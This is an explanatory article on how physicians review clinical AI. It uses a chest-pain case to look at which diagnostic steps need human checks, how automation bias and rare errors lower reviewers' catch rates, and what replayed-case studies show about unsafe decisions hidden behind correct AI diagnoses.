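# Physician review of clinical AI, step by step: where a human check is needed, how often, and how well clinicians catch AI errors

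## The steps of a diagnosis and the ways a physician can check them

Physician review of clinical AI means that a doctor checks what an AI system concludes or does in a patient's care. Clinical AI includes narrow tools, such as software that reads X-rays or warns of drug interactions, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which can question a patient, choose tests, name a diagnosis and propose treatment. All of these systems make mistakes, and a human check is the usual way to stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. Checking takes physicians' time, which is much of what hospitals hoped AI would save, and physicians miss some errors. The amount of review needed to keep patients safe therefore depends on where in a case the AI tends to go wrong and how often the reviewer catches it.

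The question has become pressing because AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of actions on their own, can now handle a case from the first complaint to discharge, in some tests more accurately than physicians. Checking everything an agent does saves a doctor little work, but a doctor who checks only the end of the case may discover a bad decision after it has caused harm. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, implementers and users of health-care AI in the United States. They found that vendors promote agents as autonomous, but the agents in use work under near-total human oversight.

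### One patient with chest pain

A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department after two hours of chest pressure. Whoever diagnoses her has to distinguish between poor blood flow to the heart muscle, a tear in the wall of the aorta, a clot in the lungs, and many causes outside the heart and blood vessels. *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain* groups the possibilities in roughly this way. Most patients like her have nothing dangerous. According to *The Radiologist as a Gatekeeper in Chest Pain*, 10–20% have an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack, or the unstable angina that can precede one), and only about a third of those have a heart attack. Heart attacks are more common among people who come by ambulance. In the cohort study *Chest pain in the ambulance; prevalence, causes and outcome*, 10.5% had one, and half left hospital without a specific diagnosis.

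A step is one decision or action in working up such a patient. An AI system's trajectory is the ordered series of steps it takes in one case. Her case has seven kinds of step, though doctors repeat some of them.

| Step | In this patient | What a wrong decision could do |
|---|---|---|
| History | Ask when the pain began, what it feels like, where it spreads, what medicines she takes | Without the question about a sudden, tearing pain, nobody thinks of the aorta |
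| Examination | Measure blood pressure in both arms, listen to heart and lungs, look for a swollen leg | A missed sign removes a clue to an aortic tear or a lung clot |
| Ordering tests | Record an electrocardiogram (ECG); measure troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and repeat it later | A single early troponin can be normal during a heart attack; a needless scan costs time and radiation |
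| Interpretation | Read the ECG and the troponin values | An ECG wrongly read as normal delays treatment |
| Working diagnosis | Name the likeliest cause and the ones still open | Settling on heartburn too early ends the search |
| Treatment | Give an antiplatelet drug, which hinders clotting; reopen a blocked artery | Leaving the drug out lets a clot grow; a clot-dissolving drug given for an aortic tear can kill |
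| Disposition | Admit her, observe her or send her home | She has her heart attack at home, untreated |

Physicians working without AI already make mistakes at several of these steps. *Challenges and Burdens in the Coronary Artery Disease Care Pathway* attributes missed heart attacks to misread ECGs and to tests that nobody ordered. It lists the usual misdiagnoses as nonspecific chest pain, gastrointestinal disease, musculoskeletal pain and arrhythmia. The same review reports that doctors miss acute coronary syndromes more often in women (5%) than in men (3%). Earlier studies cited in *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* found that emergency departments mistakenly send home between 2.1% and 4.6% of their heart-attack patients, who are then about twice as likely to die as those who are kept in the hospital. Admitting everyone would prevent these mistaken discharges, but it would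 also fill beds and put healthy people through tests.

Many emergency doctors use the HEART score to decide who can go home. It combines the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. Every input except age comes from an earlier step, so a reviewer who checks only whether the score permits discharge is assuming that the history and the ECG reading are correct.

### What a physician can do at each step

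The physician can perform a step in person, with or without advice from the AI. Under approval before action, the AI makes a proposal, which takes effect only after a human authorises it. Under review after the fact, a human checks all or a sample of the steps that have already taken effect. The hospital can use a sample to estimate how often its AI errs, but this does not help patients outside the sample. The hospital can also leave the step entirely to the AI, as already happens for some narrow tasks. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which software screened for eye disease without a specialist reading the images, and found 87.2% of cases.

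Hospitals can also use a rule to combine these roles. In selective review, the system accepts some outputs without review and sends the rest to a physician, for instance every ECG that the software marks as uncertain.

When a physician should check a step depends largely on how fast an error would do harm and whether anyone could undo it. A physician can review an unnecessary blood test the next day. Nobody can take back a clot-dissolving drug, so a physician has to check that decision before the drug is given. Discharge falls in between, because the hospital can call the patient and ask her to return, provided that the reviewer gets to her case within hours. But requiring approval can itself cause the delay it was meant to prevent, for example if her antiplatelet drug waits an hour for a signature.

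Engineers worked on this division of labour long before clinical agents existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, on a scale of ten levels. At level one the human does everything. At level five the computer acts on its suggestion if the human approves, at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto the action, at level seven it acts and then informs the human, and at level ten it acts without regard to the human.

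In the chest-pain case, the history, examination and tests acquire information. Interpretation analyses that information, the working diagnosis involves both analysis and decision, and treatment and disposition are decisions that a person or a machine then carries out. A hospital might let an AI take the history and read the ECG unreviewed, but require a physician to approve treatment and discharge. The weakness of this arrangement is that the approving physician knows only what the AI collected. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes the human's work as well as replacing part of it. If the AI never asked whether the pain went through to the back, its summary will still seem complete.

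### Reviewing the final diagnosis or reviewing the steps

Checking only the final diagnosis takes the least work, but it can miss potentially harmful decisions made along the way. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital to several AI systems, releasing the evidence in the order in which it had become known. Clinicians then rated a sample of the resulting sequences of decisions. Among those that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm. For example, an AI system can correctly diagnose a heart attack at discharge after omitting the antiplatelet drug on day one, or after planning to send a high-risk patient home too soon.

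Clinicians judged harm by the foreseeable consequences of the care, which no patient received, and they often disagreed about what counted as harmful. But even at 42.9%, the low end of the 95% interval, a correct diagnosis would be poor evidence that the steps leading to it were safe.

The choice also changes what a review rate means. It is the share of steps that a human checks or, in studies that count cases, the share of cases, and the two can differ widely. The 96 admissions contained 457 decision points. A physician who checked only the last one in every admission would have reviewed 100% of the cases but 21% of the decision points, and would have reached the other 79% after those points in the patient's care had passed.

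Scoring only the end result hides harmful steps in other fields too. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues mention a benchmark for web-browsing agents that gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting the task.

### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

Reviewing more steps helps only if the reviewer notices the errors in them. The catch rate is the probability that a reviewer notices an AI error in something they review. The best-known threat to it is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The idea comes from aviation, where Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots in computerised cockpits. In *Automation bias*, they described the errors that follow when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

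These errors come in two forms. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice. For example, the AI labels the woman's ECG normal, and the doctor sends her home despite the changes on the tracing. In an omission error, the person fails to act because no prompt came. If the AI does not suggest a second troponin test (an omitted action), a doctor who would have ordered one unaided but now does not makes an omission error.

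In *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka tested whether the aid itself causes the lapses or whether people are simply inattentive. Eighty students flew simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of those six, and students with one to 65%. The aid also gave wrong instructions on six occasions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though a gauge on the same screen contradicted the aid. Over all 100 events, however, the aid prevented more errors than it introduced, with 89% correct responses in the aided group and 84% in the unaided group.

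A further experiment in the same report tested whether a second person catches what the first one misses. Skitka compared students working alone with pairs who shared responsibility for monitoring. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either type of error, and neither did putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Explaining automation bias to the students beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. The participants were undergraduates pressing buttons, but the co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, and a busy physician has other tasks too. The omission result is more troubling for clinical AI, because physicians identified omitted time-critical actions more often than any other failure in the trajectories of Chen and colleagues.

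*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) is a systematic review of this research for clinical decision support, meaning software that advises clinicians. It covers 74 studies from several fields. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues measured both error types by asking 120 medical students near the end of their degree to prescribe for invented patients, each of whom had one dangerous drug on the list. Without alerts, the students missed the dangerous drug 49.1% of the time. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%. When the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one instead, they missed the dangerous drug 77.8% of the time and withheld the safe one 64.3% of the time. The students had been told that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which they could open with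 one click.

### Over-trust, under-checking and unwarranted rejection

A doctor can miss an AI error in two ways that look alike in the patient's record. The doctor may open the ECG, see something odd, and still accept the AI's "normal" reading, which is over-trust. Or the doctor may never open the ECG, which is under-checking. Human-factors researchers call under-checking complacency, and Goddard and colleagues describe it as insufficient monitoring of the automation's output. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are most prone to it when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and when their shift is ending. Doctors may therefore review a better AI less carefully.

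Making doctors open the ECG addresses under-checking, and a log of what they opened would show whether it worked. But opening the ECG would not prevent every error, because some people in earlier experiments followed wrong advice even after viewing all the information that contradicted it, which Lyell and colleagues call "looking but not seeing".

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. Students did this when they overrode correct alerts and prescribed 8.3% of the dangerous drugs anyway. A false override is a reviewer's change that turns a sound AI decision into a wrong one, as when the AI advises admission and the doctor sends the woman home with antacids. Repeated false alarms encourage such overrides. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* links frequent, unspecific alerts to fatigue and low trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review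 of 57 studies, found that trust collapsed after clinicians saw a system err, even when its performance stayed within the expected range. Pushing reviewers to be more suspicious can therefore raise both the catch rate and the number of false overrides.

Some steps are also much harder to check than others. Sánchez suggests that people gain from AI in tasks such as mammography partly because they can verify a flagged spot by looking at it, whereas checking an open-ended diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested that explanation directly, but it fits the chest-pain case. A cardiologist can check an ECG reading in about a minute, but someone has to ask the woman about her pain again to check the working diagnosis properly.

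## Calculating what a given review rate can achieve

The number of harmful errors that reach the patient depends on how often the AI makes them, how many steps a physician reviews, and how well the physician catches errors in those steps. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these factors combine. It is not a published result, and several of its assumptions do not hold in real cases.

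### A case with six steps

Suppose the AI makes a harmful error at a given step with probability e. Let r be the review rate, d the catch rate, and f the chance that a reviewer makes a correct step wrong by overriding it. Assume that a reviewer who catches an error also corrects it.

An error can then remain in two ways. Either the AI erred and nobody mended the error, which has probability e(1 − rd), or the AI was right and the reviewer made the step wrong, which has probability (1 − e)rf. Adding the two gives:

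remaining error at a step = e(1 − rd) + (1 − e)rf

If the steps are independent of one another, the chance that all of them end up sound is the product of their separate chances. With Π standing for multiplication over all the steps:

chance of at least one harmful error in the case = 1 − Π(1 − remaining error)

The table applies this to a six-step case in which the AI errs at 4% of steps and the reviewer catches 60% of errors.

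| Review | False overrides (f) | Remaining error per step | Cases with at least one harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.0% | 21.7% |
| Half the steps, chosen at random | 0% | 2.8% | 15.7% |
| Every step | 0% | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| Every step | 2% | 3.5% | 19.3% |

An error rate of 4% per step affects more than one patient in five over six steps. The real rate may be higher. At 4%, less than a fifth of the admissions that Chen and colleagues replayed would have contained a harmful decision, but clinicians found a harmful decision in over half of the rated sequences with an acceptable diagnosis.

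With a catch rate of 60%, reviewing every step still leaves 9.2% of cases affected. A physician who reviews every step would have to catch about 79% of errors to bring that share below 5%, and about 96% to bring it below 1%. If there are no false overrides, the effect of review depends only on the product of the review rate r and the catch rate d. For example, a physician who reviews half the steps and catches 80% of the errors in them prevents as many errors as one who reviews every step and catches 40%.

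False overrides change the result a great deal. In the last row of the table the reviewer spoils only one sound step in fifty, but there are 24 sound steps for every wrong one, so these few mistakes cancel most of the benefit. Reviewing a step reduces errors only if the reviewer mends more than he or she introduces:

de > f(1 − e)

At e = 4% and d = 60%, f has to stay below 2.5%. A more accurate AI needs a more precise reviewer, so with the same d and an AI that errs at 1% of steps, f has to stay below 0.6%.

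This condition counts every error as equally bad. If a missed error does harm H and a false override does harm C, the condition becomes deH > f(1 − e)C. Keeping a healthy woman with chest pain in hospital overnight does much less harm than sending home a woman who is having a heart attack, so a cautious reviewer of discharges can be worth having even if f is well above 2.5%.

### Choosing which steps to review

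If two of the six steps have a 10% error rate and the other four have 1%, the average is still 4%. Without review, 22.2% of cases contain a harmful error. Reviewing the two high-risk steps lowers this to 11.5%, while reviewing two of the lower-risk steps lowers it only to 21.2%. Reviewing all six lowers it to 9.3%, so reviewing just the two high-risk steps achieves most of the benefit with a third of the reviews.

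At a false override rate of 2%, checking every step is worse than checking only the two risky steps (19.4% against 14.8%), because the reviewer introduces more errors on the safe steps than he or she corrects.

All of this assumes the hospital knows which steps are risky. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, cites two business agents whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The review rate needed therefore depends on both the AI's accuracy and how well its stated confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones.

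Reviewer quality matters at least as much. *READY or Not* (2026), which tests whether business agents are reliable enough to deploy, recalculated its results under different assumptions about the people who take over referred cases. When their assumed success rate fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points. No policy that still let an agent handle some cases alone got above 77.5% reliability.

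### Errors that spread from step to step

The model treats steps as independent, but an agent builds each step on the earlier ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes contamination, in which the agent keeps and reuses a wrong result, from a cascade, in which one error influences several later events. If the AI records the woman's tearing pain as heartburn, it may order the wrong tests, misinterpret the results and send her home.

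Suppose that after the first error, each later step has a 50% chance of going wrong. The original measure, the share of unreviewed cases with at least one harmful error, stays at 21.7% because one error is enough for a case to count. But the average number of harmful errors per case rises from 0.24 to 0.50.

In this variant, one physician check with a 60% catch rate prevents 0.075 errors per case, whichever step it falls on. An early check stops errors from spreading, but a late check has more errors to find, and the two effects cancel out. If a physician has time for only one check, the choice of step then depends on which errors do the most damage.

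Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, prove that a limited number of checks should come close together at the start of a long task and never get closer together later. The proof assumes that the AI's error grows with the number of stages since the last check, and that each check takes more effort as the work to inspect accumulates. They tested the principle on literature reviews and web pages.

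It fits medicine less well. Its measure of quality gives every stage the same weight, but the decisions that can kill a patient with chest pain, treatment and discharge, come late. It also assumes that the AI's output between checks does not change what later stages require, but a drug the AI gives on day one changes what the patient needs on day two.

### Rare errors and long sessions

The catch rate isn't fixed either, because people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the best clinical evidence. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists. With these included, about 1% of the images showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all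 100 in one session, knowing that it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% missed in routine work. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence, and spotting cancers differs from spotting an AI's errors. But if a reviewer's catch rate fell from 88% to 70% in the same way, the share of six-step cases with a harmful error would rise from 2.8% to 7.0%.

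Even rarer errors may be harder to catch. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport baggage and found very poor detection of the rarest items. False alarms may also fall. According to Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people searching for rare targets typically become more reluctant to report one and give up sooner, which would lower both d and f. Evans and colleagues saw false alarms drop from 27% to 20%, though this could have been chance. One exception could matter for reviewers, who look for many kinds of mistake at once. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found no prevalence effect when people with a computer aid searched mammograms for a range of targets, although they still missed many cancers when the aid was wrong.

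Complacency about reliable automation also lowers the catch rate, but making the system less reliable does not solve the problem. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

Attention can also change from one task to the next. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents that sometimes made mistakes with no visible sign. Right after an obvious failure, they resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but a catch rate measured right after an obvious failure could be far higher than the rate in routine work.

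Some decline in checking may be rational. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, adapts the mathematics of searching for hidden objects to a worker who checks AI drafts. The worker weighs minutes spent checking against minutes lost later to a missed error. In the paper's example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, while a missed error loses 600 minutes. Checking then saves time overall as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. While the AI's error rate stays above that threshold, a well-informed worker checks a better AI for less time and still lets through errors in about 0.85% of drafts, so improvements in the AI save time without making the output safer.

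Showing that an AI's error rate is below the threshold requires checking 352 drafts in a row without finding an error. If a missed error were a hundred times as harmful, as it easily could be in medicine, the threshold would fall to about 0.008% and the number of drafts would rise to roughly 36,000. Lijo's experiment used AI reviewers, so it is unclear how closely human reviewers follow his model.

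Long review sessions are the other suspected cause of falling catch rates. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* recounts that researchers first described the vigilance decrement, a decline in detection with time on task, in Second World War radar operators, whose detection declined within 30-minute sessions. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) therefore proposes a system that considers the reviewer's workload when deciding which cases to refer.

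But the decrement may not apply to physicians who control their own pace. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, a large controlled study in clinical practice, found that when readers chose their own speed and breaks, overall accuracy rose with time on task and false alarms fell. Physicians who must approve AI actions as they arrive don't have that control, so the older laboratory results may be the better guide for them.

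### Errors that physician and AI share

A single catch rate also hides large differences between kinds of error. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits) but only 21% of those about benign masses.

Suppose that half of an AI's ECG errors are obvious and half are subtle, and that cardiologists catch 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. The overall catch rate is 50%, so with e at 4%, errors remain in 2% of readings. A new version of the AI then stops making the obvious errors. Its error rate halves to 2%, but the catch rate drops to 20%, although the cardiologists are as careful as before. Errors now remain in 1.6% of readings, only a fifth fewer than before. A hospital that still assumed a 50% catch rate would expect errors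 to remain in 1% of readings.

Physicians and AI are likely to share errors when they rely on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, AI advice helps to the extent that it adds to what the person already knows, and hurts to the extent that the person combines the two badly. They study the mistake of correlation neglect, which is treating the AI's opinion as independent evidence when it is not. A doctor who sees a raised troponin, and then an AI warning based on the same troponin, may count one test result twice.

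The best arrangement then depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If the overlap is small, advice helps even a person who combines evidence badly, until the AI becomes so good that it does better alone. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI's advice makes the person's decisions worse and is best withheld until the AI improves. If the overlap is large, assistance is never the best option, and the decision should pass directly from the human alone to the AI alone. In all three cases, automation eventually becomes the best option if the AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. These results come from a model and were not tested on physicians, but they suggest that a reviewer who has examined the patient contributes more than one who has only read the AI's notes.

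### When to automate, assist or defer

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, by the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), frames the choice between human and AI as a problem that a hospital could in principle solve with data. It considers yes-or-no questions for which the AI gives a probability x that the answer is yes. The probability must be calibrated, meaning that the answer is yes in 70% of the cases given 70%. Acting alone, the AI is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x answers correctly.

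If V(x) is lower than the AI's own accuracy, involving a person makes the answer worse on average, and the system should automate the case. Otherwise, it should send the case to a person. A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer, so automation is worthwhile only because people use advice imperfectly.

Agarwal and colleagues measured V by asking 1,501 members of the public to judge 30 factual statements each. Participants could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. When the AI gave a statement a 50% probability of being true, participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, participants were less accurate than the AI alone. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

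The researchers then used V to design several policies and tested them in a second experiment.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, who see only one of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, who see its probability | 74.9% |

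The AI alone would have scored 73.3%, slightly better than people deciding every case with its help. Dividing the cases between people and the AI scored higher than both approaches, and showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added almost nothing to the score.

The paper's 2026 version recalculates the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The share of statements that should go to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people judged every statement after seeing this model's probability, accuracy would be 83.0%, compared with 86.4% for the model alone. These predictions assume that people respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

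Physicians may respond differently. The participants mainly trusted their own judgement too much, whereas an earlier study cited in the paper found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The experiment also counted all mistakes equally. A hospital that cares more about missed heart attacks than about needless admissions would have to measure V for that goal and set different boundaries. The method also assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability shown, which is unlikely to hold when the human and the AI share much of their evidence. In this experiment, human and AI judgements were only weakly correlated (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones).

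No general formula can replace such measurements. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that a rule for combining two parties' predictions can be reliable in every situation only if it essentially follows one party and lets the other decide at most the obvious cases. To do better, a hospital needs to know something about the errors its own physicians and AI make.

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows how expert judgements can supply part of that knowledge. In the systems it studies, one AI component writes an answer and another scores it. Experts first judge a set of pilot answers. A statistical test then selects a score threshold and a maximum number of attempts that keep the error rate among answers released without review below a set limit, at a chosen level of confidence. A stricter threshold always releases fewer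 answers, but Cho and Sun prove that it does not always lower the error rate among the released answers.

With a 5% limit on questions about financial reports, the share of answers released rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as expert judgements accumulated, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. The guarantee holds only while the AI and the mix of tasks stay the same as in the pilot, so a hospital that updated its model would have to collect the experts' judgements again.

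## Replayed cases: where AI goes wrong and what a correction does

Calculating what review can achieve requires a real error rate for each step. Researchers get most of their estimates by replaying finished cases in stages and having the AI make a decision at each stage before it sees more. This puts no patient at risk and lets researchers test several systems on the same admission.

### How a replay works

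Chen and colleagues used an AI model to split each hospital record into events, each with a word-for-word quotation and the day the doctors could first have known about it. If the timing was unclear, the researchers released the event on the latest plausible day, so that any mistake would give the AI being tested information too late rather than too early. They hid the doctors' opinions, plans and discharge orders from it. The AI made its first decision at admission and another on each later day that brought new results. Each time, it had to name the possible diagnoses, order tests, choose treatment and say where the patient should go next. At the end, it gave a final diagnosis.

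Releasing the record in pieces changes what the AI does. Chen and colleagues also gave five systems the whole record at every point and asked what they would have decided at that moment. An AI judge scored this comparison. Final diagnoses were acceptable about equally often, 77.8% of the time with the whole record and 77.4% with the piecemeal one. But in 51.2% of the earlier decisions, the systems with the whole record explicitly relied on results that did not exist yet. At admission, one model ordered fewer tests and more treatments with the whole record than with the piecemeal one. High accuracy on complete charts is therefore weak evidence of how an AI would act while the diagnosis is still open.

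One limitation of replaying cases is that the record contains results only for tests the doctors ordered, as *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out in its replay of emergency visits for chest pain. If an AI asks for a different but reasonable test, it gets no result, and it can also infer that the doctors didn't order that test.

In a replayed case, the care that the patient's doctors gave also corrects some of the AI's mistakes. At each new decision point in the replay by Chen and colleagues, the AI could see which drugs and procedures the patient had already received. If the AI leaves out an antiplatelet drug on day one, it can see on day two that the patient got the drug anyway, and the patient never gets worse because of the omission. An AI working alone would have no doctors to correct its mistakes, so replays probably understate how badly a case could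 go without a physician.

### Unsafe decisions behind correct diagnoses

Chen and colleagues audited 300 cases from three sources: the 96 admissions to a Chinese cardiology department, 96 from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from a hospital in Boston, and 108 from *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of teaching cases that clinicians built from medical licensing questions. They tested seven systems: the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, four models that anyone can download (two of them trained for medicine), and two teams of AI agents in which three "specialists" make proposals, a critic looks for faults and a lead physician agent decides. They replayed the MIMIC-IV and *ASCENT* cases with only four of the systems, all running on the researchers' own computers. MIMIC-IV's terms of use prohibit sending its records to public AI services.

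Every decision received two ratings, both based on the evidence available at the time. Validity runs from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable). Potential harm runs from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) and covers what could foreseeably result from following the decision or omitting a necessary action. Each rating reflects the decision's worst element. A decision with moderate or severe potential harm counts as potentially unsafe. The two ratings can differ, since a pointless blood test may be unacceptable but nearly harmless, and a defensible treatment may still carry a serious risk.

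An AI judge rated all the decisions. Clinicians then rated a sample of 300 trajectories with 1,372 decisions, three annotators to each decision, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. The clinicians' ratings, weighted to represent all 1,289 trajectories, give these results:

| Source | Acceptable final diagnoses reached through a potentially unsafe decision (95% interval) | Reached through an unacceptable decision |
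|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% (42.9–66.9%) | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% (59.5–87.5%) | 51.0% |
| *ASCENT* | 39.6% (25.8–55.3%) | 24.3% |

The differences between sources partly reflect the study design. Longer cases offer more chances to go wrong, and *ASCENT* cases averaged 2.7 decision points, against 4.8 in the Chinese hospital and 5.8 in MIMIC-IV. The strongest systems also handled only the Chinese admissions. For the three single models that handled all three sources, the Chinese figure rises to 63.6%, much closer to MIMIC-IV's.

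Potentially unsafe decisions in correctly diagnosed cases were less common with a better model, but they still occurred. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese admissions, but 35.2% of those correct cases included a potentially unsafe decision. Diagnostic accuracy was also a poor guide to which system was safer. Gemma-3-27B got the final diagnosis right more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but a larger share of its correct cases included a potentially harmful decision.

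In the Chinese admissions, clinicians rated 23.0% of decisions at admission as potentially unsafe, 28.0% at intermediate points and 29.0% at the last point before discharge. The rate rose only modestly and most admissions had several earlier decision points, so roughly 70% of the unsafe decisions came before the last one. All three rates are far above the 4% assumed in the six-step example, although small models made many of these decisions.

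The most common failure was an omitted time-critical action, which accounted for 42.0% of the failures that clinicians identified. Premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before the evidence has ruled out the alternatives, accounted for 15.0%. Omissions are hard to catch through approval before action. A physician can strike a dangerous drug from a list of proposed orders, but has to work out independently what the patient needs to notice that a drug is missing.

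### Clinicians disagree about what is harmful

These rates depend on ratings that vary widely between clinicians. In a pilot study, all ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions that the AI judge had flagged as errors. Chen and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was weak even about which decisions were errors at all (0.28). It was lower still about which ones could cause moderate or severe harm (0.16), and close to chance about which were unacceptable (0.04).

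Inconsistent ratings can inflate the share of cases with at least one unsafe decision. If raters wrongly marked 5% of safe decisions as unsafe, a case with four safe decisions would have a 19% chance of looking unsafe. Taking the median of three ratings and the senior review both partly guard against this. Senior physicians also checked a random tenth of the decisions on which the annotators had not strongly disagreed, and moved only 2.0% of these across a threshold. But they could see the annotators' ratings and were co-authors of the paper. All the raters were instructed to judge by the evidence available at the time, but they knew the patient's final diagnosis, which makes an early omission look more obvious than it was.

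The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The general finding is better supported, because AI judges from three different developers all found a potentially unsafe decision in most of the correctly diagnosed Chinese cases they checked. If clinicians cannot agree on which decisions are wrong, two physicians reviewing the same case will correct different things, and any catch rate depends on who defined the errors.

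The main AI judge could not replace the clinicians. Its agreement with them was moderate on final diagnoses (kappa 0.54) and poor on potential harm (0.21). It rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. The clinicians gave a lower rating to 71.0% of the decisions it rated severe. These figures imply that clinicians agreed with only about a third of its alarms, and that it missed more than a quarter of the decisions they considered unsafe. A hospital that used this judge to choose which decisions physicians review would send them many false alarms and still miss some unsafe decisions.

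### Which steps go wrong

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) compared how 21 models performed at each stage of 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each case, the models answered questions on the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), then the tests, the final diagnosis and the management. Failure rates were highest for the differential diagnosis, often above 80%, and lowest for the final diagnosis.

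A failure rate of 80% can come from fairly accurate judgments of individual options, because a model failed a question unless it chose every correct option and no wrong one. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, for example, would get all ten right in about 20% of questions. Average accuracy over all question types was 81–90%, depending on the model. Even on this more lenient measure, the models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis.

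Rao and colleagues left the models' optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered the scores. But the cases are public, and the models may have seen them in training, which could have raised the scores. A single medical student scored each answer.

The early weakness that Rao and colleagues found is consistent with risk rising towards discharge. An incomplete list of possible diagnoses does little damage if the doctor orders the right tests anyway, but it becomes dangerous when nobody looks for the missing condition and the patient goes home. A reviewer can easily add a diagnosis at the start of a case. By discharge, the only sign of the omission may be a test that no one ordered.

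Wu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models (models with downloadable weights) on 400 replayed chest-pain visits, taken from a benchmark of 9,302 visits in MIMIC-IV. Each model received the triage record and the history, ordered tests one at a time, and decided when it had enough information. In 139 visits, the patient had a time-critical condition: a heart attack, a clot in the lungs, an aortic tear, a collapsed lung or fluid compressing the heart. The models missed between 24% and 45% of these conditions.

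In the heart-attack cases they got wrong, the models typically looked at only one of the three available troponin values. They often stopped once a coronary cause seemed excluded, so they didn't order the CT scan that would have shown a lung clot or an aortic tear. For the 58-year-old woman, a model could diagnose non-cardiac chest pain after one normal early troponin and order no scan.

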